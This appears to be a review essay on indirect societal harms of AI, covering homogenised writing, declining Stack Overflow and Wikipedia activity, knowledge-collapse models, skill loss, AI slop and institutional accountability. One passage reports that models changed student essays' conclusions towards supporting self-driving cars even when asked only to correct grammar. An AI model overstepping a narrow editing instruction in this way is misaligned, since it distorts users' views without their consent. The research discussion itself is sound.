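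Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers, and access to five ideas raised scores by 8.1%. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But each story's similarity to the rest of its group, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five. The unaided stories' similarity scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of the range. The effect is clear, but someone reading a handful of the stories would probably not notice it.

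The differences are much larger when models write alone. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that most research of this kind compares people with models and leaves out people who use models. A writer who edits heavily could restore much of the variety.

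Most writers seem to edit AI drafts very little. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals and then edit an AI version until it reflected their views. The writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs untouched, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes, without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes.

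The writing became more alike partly because AI raised apparent confidence by 18 points out of 100 for writers who had seemed unsure of themselves, but by less than 3 for those who already seemed confident. Many writers would be glad to lose this difference.

The content of an essay can change too. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. About half of those 55 had it write much of the text. Their essays were unusually similar, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than in the group without AI. However, they chose to rely on the chatbot, perhaps because they had no strong opinion in the first place.

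A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. When the students revised their own drafts, they made small changes in different directions. Models from three companies, given the same drafts and comments, made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, towards supporting self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers asked them only to correct its grammar.

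In Röttger and colleagues' study, British participants came across as slightly more extreme when they wrote with AI, whereas Americans who used AI heavily in Abdulhai and colleagues' study came across as more neutral. The results probably differ because the British participants gave the model an opinion to expand, while the Americans could let the model answer the question for them.

AI suggestions can also make one group write more like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions as they typed. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival. With suggestions,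 essays became more alike within each country, and Indian participants wrote more like Americans. For instance, the Indians chose more Western foods and described their own festivals as an outsider might. The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, but the direction of the change is easy to explain by what the model suggested.

Outside the laboratory, the style of writing seems to have changed more than its content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same.

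### From the screen into speech

If people pick up a chatbot's wording, its influence could reach texts and conversations in which nobody uses AI. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this in about 825,000 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. They had GPT models edit human texts to find the words the models added most. They then compared each word's use with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT.

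Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve", a word that the models favoured, appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

An experiment with 496 people showed how chatbots could make people's language more alike. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

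The podcasts suggest that some habits don't last. "Delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology episodes, after people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI and newer models had stopped using it so often. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. Words that the models rarely use did not become rarer in the podcasts, so these speakers added to their vocabulary without clearly losing any of it. The study is strong evidence that chatbots influence how people talk, but it only weakly supports the claim that people now talk more alike.

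### Whether opinions follow

An assistant that favours one side of an argument might change what its users think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. Its slant affected the opinions in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

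The researchers chose this slant on purpose, and a company that did the same to steer its users would be misusing its model. But writers see the same words whether a slant was planned or arose by accident in training, so the result is still relevant to unintended influence. It can't show whether ordinary assistants have slants strong enough to matter. The essays on self-driving cars suggest that some do on certain subjects, though Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether those edits changed anyone's mind.

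A much longer experiment found very little persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

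The eight weeks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. One reason for the gap is that people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The mentions also had little effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

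Since a deliberate and carefully tested instruction moved people so little, an accidental tendency to mention one side in passing during casual chat would probably move them no more.

Writing help is different because the user has already chosen the subject and reads every sentence as something to put their name to. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with either a balanced chatbot or one that favoured social media. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slant that has little effect when a subject comes up in passing can therefore matter when the user is already discussing that subject.

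Neither experiment measures homogenisation directly. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each person's own view, which pushes supporters and opponents towards each other, whereas a slant from training would push everyone in the same direction. A direct test would follow people for months as they write with ordinary assistants and check whether their opinions become more alike.

### Better for each writer, worse for the group

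Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Suppose ten teams are looking for a cure, and each pursues its own idea with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a chatbot gives all ten the same, slightly better idea, with a 15% chance of working, each team is better off. But they all succeed or fail together, so the chance of a cure drops to 15%. A team that gave up the chatbot would lower its own chance of success and could not, alone, bring the group's chance back to 65%.

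The example is exaggerated, because the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study became only slightly more alike. But it shows that variety is valuable when a group needs one very good idea or needs somebody to notice what everyone else missed. It does no harm for thank-you notes to be similar if they are all equally clear.

Such a loss would pass all three tests for an indirect societal harm, but it is hard to show that anyone is worse off. These experiments measure similarity, not missed discoveries or worse decisions, so most of this evidence does not yet meet Li and colleagues' requirement of a specific bad outcome. The Indian participants' essays come closest to meeting it, because they lost details that mattered to the culture they described.

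### Whether prompts and other models restore variety

Some researchers think the problem lies in how companies set up their products. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving a model ten personas, which together produced 300 varied plots for writers to use. It suggests that stories may become more alike because everyone gets the same assistant, not because of a limit in the technology.

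Schaeffer and colleagues also found that telling models to answer as a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of variety. But the number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the gain may have been in phrasing.

Users have little reason to ask for variety, because they see their own text and not the thousands of others that resemble it. Warning them may not help. When Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited no more than before and liked the AI text just as much. Switching to another company's model would not have helped either, because all three models in the study changed people's writing in much the same way.

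Companies could instead use hidden instructions to make variety the default. That costs little, but users may not like the results. Röttger and colleagues stopped the AI from exaggerating writers' views by using a more elaborate method, but fewer people accepted the text. A company that put variety first might lose customers to one that didn't, so the same dilemma exists between companies.

### Earlier media and second-language writers

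Printing and broadcasting also made language more uniform, and few people now regret standard spelling. A common standard helps strangers understand each other, so more uniform language is not a harm in itself. Yakura and colleagues think chatbots resemble early broadcasting because a few sources reach very many people. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that LLMs have a broader effect than earlier technologies because they affect language, points of view and reasoning together. Newsreaders might have influenced how listeners spoke, but chatbots can also rewrite users' own writing.

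People can also resist by avoiding words they recognise as a chatbot's, as they did with "delve". This doesn't work when an idea is missing, because there is nothing to recognise and avoid.

A more uniform style can clearly help people writing in a second language. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI. This benefits people whom landlords or employers would otherwise judge by their grammar. The Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also finished each text 35% faster with AI suggestions. But about half of their text came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans, so they were also more exposed to the foods and festivals it tended to suggest.

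Current assistants do not reliably correct a writer's English without changing the ideas, as the edits to the essays on self-driving cars show, though in principle an assistant could. The writers who most need help with the language may find it hardest to notice that their meaning has changed.

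## Shared knowledge sources and human skills

Before chatbots, a programmer with an error message could post a question on a public site, and the answer stayed there for anyone who had the same error later. A chatbot now often gives the answer in seconds, but nobody else sees the conversation, and the programmer gets less practice at finding errors. When many people use chatbots this way, public sources of knowledge lose visitors and contributors, and people practise their skills less.

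The first effect is a possible decline of the knowledge commons, the freely shared sources, such as Wikipedia and public question sites, that depend on voluntary contributions. This decline could pass all three tests for an indirect societal harm, because people who ask a chatbot instead mean no harm, its answers are good enough for them, and one more question on a public site would change almost nothing.

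Lost contributions harm a knowledge site directly, because a question that nobody posts leaves a gap. Lost visits don't make an existing encyclopedia article worse, but they do harm the site later if fewer readers become contributors or if the site relies on advertising or donations.

### Questions that nobody posts

The best early evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a large site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the number of posts there with the numbers on four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered advanced mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. Anything that affected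 all five sites, such as a holiday, should cancel out in the comparison.

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the comparison sites. The decline averaged 15% over those six months because people took up ChatGPT gradually. The true effect may be larger, since some users of the comparison sites probably had ChatGPT too. Novices and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the missing posts were not only trivial.

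Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated lost visits to Stack Overflow separately. They compared its traffic with a weighted mix of other popular websites that had tracked it before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, daily visits fell about 12% below that mix, or by roughly a million people. Questions on the site also fell compared with the same months a year earlier, but posts in Reddit communities on the same programming topics did not. Burtch and colleagues think social ties protected the Reddit communities, because a chatbot can provide answers more easily than it can replace company.

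New questions on Stack Overflow have since almost stopped. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), programmers posted 1.34 million questions in 2022, 109,000 in 2025 and only 1,442 in July 2026. AI cannot explain all of the fall from the site's peak, because the yearly total had already dropped from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also mentions a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content. Newcomers had also long complained of hostility. In a sample of 968 posts by new users that PPC Land cites, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative scores.

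Both studies with comparison groups end in the first half of 2023, so they cannot show how much of the later fall AI caused. AI probably caused most of it, since the site still attracted more than a million questions a year when it was already known for hostility.

The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen, even though their share has risen. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The whole site received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,700 a month to 1,800, a loss of almost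 nine in ten.

None of these studies measured whether programmers now solve fewer problems. Most people who ask a chatbot are probably better off, especially those the site's regulars would have turned away. The knowledge may also have moved, for example into private chats and companies' internal pages, instead of disappearing. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the software-sharing site GitHub, found that individuals' output has become less closely tied to their participation in public discussion and review. It does not establish whether other channels have taken over.

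A move to private channels would still leave the public with less shared knowledge. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it, which can use them to improve its model while competitors and the public cannot.

### Visits to Wikipedia and news sites

Wikipedia has clearly lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost contributors is much weaker. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The drop became visible only after the foundation corrected its figures. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that some apparently human visitors were bots designed to avoid detection.

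The foundation blames AI and social media, but a comparison with the previous year cannot separate their effects. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a 23% fall in monthly visits between 2022 and 2025. The article's author doubts that AI is the main cause and suggests that younger people increasingly scroll through short fragments instead of searching for articles.

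Researchers have isolated one cause, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the German or French versions of the same articles, where readers were less exposed to the summaries. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that the study found a drop of about 5% in visits from search engines, and notes that Google disputes the measure.

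The 5% is an average that includes many searches without a summary. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which clicks to other websites fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared. Users rated their experience no better with the summaries than without.

Studies of Wikipedia's editors have found nothing like the collapse at Stack Overflow. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages spoken where ChatGPT was available with languages spoken where it was not, and found that the number of edits changed in a few languages of both kinds. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared recent articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that do not. After ChatGPT's release, edits stayed about level for the similar articles and rose for the others, so ChatGPT may have prevented some growth. 404 Media's *Wikipedia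 Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors, but this is still a prediction.

News sites pay their contributors, so a drop in visits can more directly reduce the number of journalists they employ. But the available figures are weak evidence that this is happening. PPC Land reports that Teads, an advertising company, saw page views fall by 10% to 15% across its publishers in the third quarter of 2025. It also reports that Bauer Media is closing a German digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, partly because of AI Overviews. Neither case has a comparison group, and Teads's figure is not limited to news. Data from another advertising firm suggest that news publishers have largely avoided the decline, which has been largest for health and education sites.

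### How public knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a drop in contributions could shrink the stock of public knowledge, even to nothing, rather than only slow its growth. In the model, this can happen even when everyone makes sensible choices.

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a doctor has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. Working out a case also adds a little to general knowledge, but almost all of that benefit goes to other people. If an AI agent gives accurate advice about the case, each person has reason to put in less effort, and the community then learns less.

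Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a simple equation:

Gₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Gₜ + λeₜ.

Here Gₜ is the stock of general knowledge in year t, δ is the share that becomes outdated each year, eₜ is people's average effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds.

Suppose a profession has 100 units of general knowledge. Each year a tenth of it becomes outdated and the members' effort adds 10 units, so the stock stays at 100. If AI advice leads members to halve their effort, they add only 5 units a year, and the stock shrinks until it levels off at 50, where the yearly loss is also 5 units.

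For knowledge to collapse, people must also make even less effort as the stock shrinks. They do so because studying a case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. If effort falls in proportion to the stock, the profession in the example adds knowledge equal to 5% of its current stock each year and loses 10%, so the stock shrinks by 5% a year towards zero.

Whether this happens in the full model depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. A self-sustaining collapse is possible only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, the level at which a 10% lower reward cuts effort by about a third. In that case, a community with plenty of general knowledge can keep it while AI advice is moderately accurate, but loses all of it once the advice becomes accurate enough. If effort responds less strongly, better advice still reduces general knowledge,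 but a community with some knowledge does not get stuck at zero.

As AI advice becomes more accurate, people's welfare generally rises at first and then falls. Further gains in accuracy eventually add little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Better ways of pooling what people know always raise welfare.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge, that nobody earns anything by adding to the public stock, and that the AI adds no general knowledge of its own. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they instead assume that AI produces some general knowledge, the stock can still fall, but not to zero.

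Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity either. In medicine, for example, long compulsory training probably keeps it low. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model replaces everyone at once in each period, so no older generation is left to teach the next.

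The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the model's first step, in which people contribute less, but does not show that general knowledge is shrinking. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper proposes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, but without a measured elasticity, a regulator could not know where to set the cap or whether it was needed. Better support for shared sources, which Kallel and El Louadi prefer, would be useful even if no collapse was coming.

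### Models that learn from other models

Some published text now comes from AI, and developers may use it to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that this could lead to model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from earlier models' output. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) quotes the *Nature* paper's finding that the "tails of the original content distribution disappear", where the tails are the rare cases.

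Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model's output mentions it at exactly the same rate. If developers train a second model on only 1,000 texts generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions the disease. In that case, the second model cannot learn about it, and neither can any model trained only on the second model's output.

This example assumes that new data replace the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that models can avoid collapse if developers add AI text to the human text they already have. The original text about the disease then stays in the collection, although its share keeps shrinking.

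*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) was more pessimistic. It compared models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data with models trained on the same amount of real data alone, and found that the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. Adding new data to old can stop errors from growing without limit over many generations of models, even if each model is still somewhat worse than one trained only on human text.

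Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that adding data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also found exceptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. It is still unclear how much real data is enough. Developers who keep their old collections and add new human text are far from training only on synthetic data.

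However, keeping old text does not provide new knowledge. A model could retain every answer on Stack Overflow and still be of little help with software released next year. Companies can fill some of these gaps with licensed data or their users' private chats, but that would update their models without adding anything to the public sources.

A related risk arises when AI pools the beliefs of people who have already learned from AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that such a system cannot reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data do better, and replacing them with one global system makes people's learning worse on at least one subject.

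### Practice and skill

People learn many skills, including writing, by doing the work themselves. Researchers can test whether AI help interferes with this learning by giving it to a random group, taking it away, and comparing that group with people who never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 Americans solved 15 problems with fractions. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and it would give them the answer straight away if they wanted. They then lost access without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

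That figure is probably too high. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had got their answers from the AI. In the second experiment, with 667 people, they instead based exclusions on a short test given before the AI became available. The gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations (71% against 77%). A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

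In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The AI users chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

People took these tests minutes after losing access to the AI, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Some may have tried less hard without losing any skill. In the first experiment, people who had been given AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the second, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

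School results suggest that the effect can last longer than a few minutes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who never had it, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues report that a version of the tutor designed to guide students partly prevented this loss.

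AI can also improve skills when people still do the practising. The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, an effect far larger than the losses in the fraction experiments. This may be because the AI coached people instead of doing the task for them, but the review cautions that such trials vary the tool people get, not how they think while using it.

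Skill losses from AI help can look larger than they are when people choose whether to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for help.

There is much less good evidence about experienced professionals. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which customer-support staff and other workers did their jobs faster with AI, but these studies measured performance with the tool, not after it was taken away. Liu and colleagues describe most earlier evidence of skill loss as correlational or based on small samples. A surgeon or an accountant may not lose as much skill as a student who is still learning the basics.

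Skill loss becomes a societal harm if too few people can still check a model's answers or teach beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level work and growth slows because fewer novices learn from experts. No experiment has yet tested this across a whole profession.

People raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and some skills may not be worth keeping if a reliable tool is always available. Few people need to do long division on paper, for example. A skill is more worth keeping when someone has to notice wrong answers or cope when the tool fails.

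### Low-quality AI content

People can also make public information worse by what they add to it. "AI slop" is a loose term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video that people produce quickly and in bulk, usually to attract attention. Weedon and colleagues' report comes from a March 2026 meeting at Columbia University, where 20 people from technology companies, research, journalism and advocacy discussed AI slop but did not agree on a definition.

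Harms can be divided into first-order harms, which people can trace to a particular item, and second-order harms, which build up as such items accumulate. A fake advertisement that steals someone's savings does first-order harm and is misuse. Second-order harms can be indirect and societal. For example, someone who makes cheap AI cartoons for toddlers may only want advertising money, and the cartoons are good enough to earn it. Closing that one channel would hardly change what toddlers see.

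There is good evidence that a lot of such material exists. One YouTube children's channel has published up to 50 new videos a day. A *New York Times* investigation of more than 1,000 short YouTube videos recommended to young children found that the site's algorithm heavily promoted AI-generated ones.

The effects are much less certain. A maker of history videos reported losing about 60% of his views in a year and blamed AI slop, but his figures alone cannot rule out other causes. Weedon and colleagues list the erosion of knowledge, damage to children's development and the loss of creative work among the second-order harms that nobody can yet measure properly. Researchers lack figures from before slop became widespread and cannot separate its effect from that of everything else people see online.

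Researchers also do not know what AI slop displaces. A child who watches an AI cartoon may lose something if it replaces a well-made programme, but much less if it replaces another bad cartoon. Finding out would require data on what a platform would otherwise have recommended, which platforms rarely share. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study public Facebook posts.

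Even the amount of slop is uncertain. According to one diagram in the Columbia report, it makes up "a huge share of the web". Elsewhere, Weedon and colleagues write more cautiously that early studies find AI content less dominant in some areas than public debate implies, and that generative AI played little part in large-scale misinformation around the 2024 elections. They also write that the theory behind model collapse is well specified, but that its course in real systems is largely unknown.

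Some crude, quickly made AI content is valuable to the people who make and watch it. In Belarus, the opposition created an AI candidate that could criticise the government without risking arrest. A platform that removed all such content would also remove political satire like this. Labelling AI content is a milder response, but it may achieve little. Research that Weedon and colleagues cite found that telling people AI had made a message changed their beliefs about who wrote it, but not how persuasive they found it.

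## Whether AI use weakens institutional judgement and accountability

Institutions also use AI themselves, and an overloaded office has a strong reason to. Suppose the imaginary complaints office clears its backlog by having a model read each letter, propose a decision and draft a reply for a caseworker to approve. Tenants hear back on time, and most of the decisions are sound. But the office may no longer have anyone who has thought about a tenant's case and can answer for the decision.

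In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the most sweeping claim about this kind of change. They call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the free press and democratic life. Their claim covers systems that predict or classify, such as facial recognition, as well as language models. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI usually does this damage when it works as intended, rather than through misuse or accidents.

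### What institutions need in order to work

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, and "organisation" for the hospitals that put them into practice. They start from the premise that, besides useful output, an institution needs a common purpose and clear roles in a hierarchy, so that everyone knows who decides and who answers for mistakes. Its members need expertise, which newcomers pick up from experienced colleagues, and enough independence to use it. The public also has to believe that the institution is competent and serves its purpose.

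Institutions must also be able to change. The March of Dimes, an American charity that began by fighting polio, turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the polio vaccine succeeded. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions adapt because people notice when a rule no longer fits, argue about it and sometimes take a personal risk by objecting.

This premise draws on a sociological tradition going back to Émile Durkheim and Max Weber. It is a plausible account of how institutions work at their best, but it does not show how often real institutions work that way.

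### Expertise, decisions and human contact

The next premise is that AI systems undermine these conditions in three ways.

AI can weaken expertise whether its output is right or wrong. If a model seems good enough to replace human judgement, managers have less reason to employ and train people who could do the work, and fewer employees pass on what they know. If the model is wrong, staff have to find and repair its errors, or the errors reach the public. Better models would reduce the problem of errors but worsen the loss of expertise, so only the loss of expertise passes the quality test for an indirect societal harm. The experiments on fractions and school mathematics support the claim that people can learn less when AI does the work, but they do not show a whole profession losing its expertise.

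AI can also cut short decision-making. When an insurer uses a filter to choose which medical bills to pay, patients may learn only that their costs have risen. Whoever configured the filter has made a choice about who gets care, but may never have to defend it. Hartzog and Silbey credit legal scholar Ari Waldman with observing that such systems move judgement from people who know healthcare to people who know software.

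Automating a decision also removes people who might refuse to carry it out. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not reporting a warning of American missiles that turned out to be a system error. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system has nothing to lose and no motive to defy its superiors. This argument does not depend on their more doubtful claim that AI systems rarely produce original ideas.

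Finally, they argue that AI isolates people by replacing the conversations in which colleagues learn to trust and disagree with each other. They cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the recipient. About 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. But these recipients were reacting to bad work rather than to a lack of contact. A survey of American schools is more relevant, since half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

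### From damage to destruction

Hartzog and Silbey accept that safeguards could work in theory, but they expect that financial pressure and the temptation to take shortcuts will weaken them. They argue that as institutions use more AI, their rules become harder to question and the public trusts the institutions less. In their view, an institution can't survive if it can neither adapt nor keep the public's trust.

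This last step is a prediction. Their most prominent example is the US "Department of Government Efficiency", which used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept separate. But the people in charge wanted to cut the agencies, so the example shows what determined officials can do with AI rather than what ordinary use leads to.

The damage to institutions could also fall well short of destroying them. An agency that embarrasses itself with an AI system can withdraw the system and hire people again. The best reason to think such corrections might fail is loss of expertise. The agency may no longer employ anyone who can recognise a bad decision, though how often this happens is unknown.

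### A judge, a university and a newspaper

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives a defendant a much longer sentence for fraud than the prosecutor recommended. The judge explains that an AI system weighed the aims of punishment in an "unknowable but reliable manner". The defendant cannot challenge the reasoning, and nobody can tell whether a similar defendant would get the same sentence. Some relevant facts, such as whether the defendant takes responsibility, are hard to reduce to a number.

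A language model could write fluent reasons for almost any punishment, so the judgment would look normal even if the judge had not worked through the case. A judge who let the model write the reasons would also miss the formative effect of writing that Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe.

In a university, the harm could come from many small, reasonable decisions. A student asks a chatbot to summarise the reading, and the lecturer uses one to prepare slides and comment on essays. Both save time, but neither learns much about how the other thinks. Hartzog and Silbey expect students to lose faith in what they are taught, and researchers to favour questions that suit quantitative tools. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects the university to survive AI, though perhaps in a form people will not like.

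The effect on a newspaper depends largely on how it uses the time a model saves. Suppose a local paper uses a model to turn the council's press releases into articles. If the reporter who used to write them now attends council meetings, readers are better off. If the paper dismisses the reporter, there may be nobody to ask why a contract went to the mayor's brother. Hartzog and Silbey argue that a model cannot have the courage to ask such a question. The paper's owners decide whether to keep a reporter who can, and competition for readers' attention may push them to cut costs.

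### When a person approves what a model drafted

A common safeguard is to have a person approve each decision. In a complaints office, a caseworker used to read a tenant's letter, decide and sign the reply, and a supervisor could ask for the reasons. Now the caseworker signs a decision that a model proposed. If the tenant appeals, the caseworker can blame the draft, the manager can say that staff were supposed to check it, and the supplier can say that its product only assists. Each is partly right, but nobody can explain the decision to the tenant. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, quoted by Hartzog and Silbey, call arrangements that obscure who is accountable "ethics sinks".

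A signature may settle who is formally responsible, but it means little if the signer had no real chance to judge the case. Suppose the caseworker used to decide 12 complaints a day, at 40 minutes each, and now has to approve 60 drafts a day, at 8 minutes each. Eight minutes may be enough to read the draft, but not the tenant's letter and all the attached records as well. Whoever set the target is then partly responsible for missed errors.

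People often make few changes to AI drafts, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment and the workers on Freelancer.com did. Both groups were writing for themselves rather than deciding someone else's case. Professionals who could lose their licence or face a lawsuit may check AI drafts more carefully.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Current use may be much higher. If the doctor has already reached a view, asking for a second opinion keeps responsibility clearer than asking for a draft. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. The survey does not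 show how often a chatbot's advice improves or worsens doctors' diagnoses.

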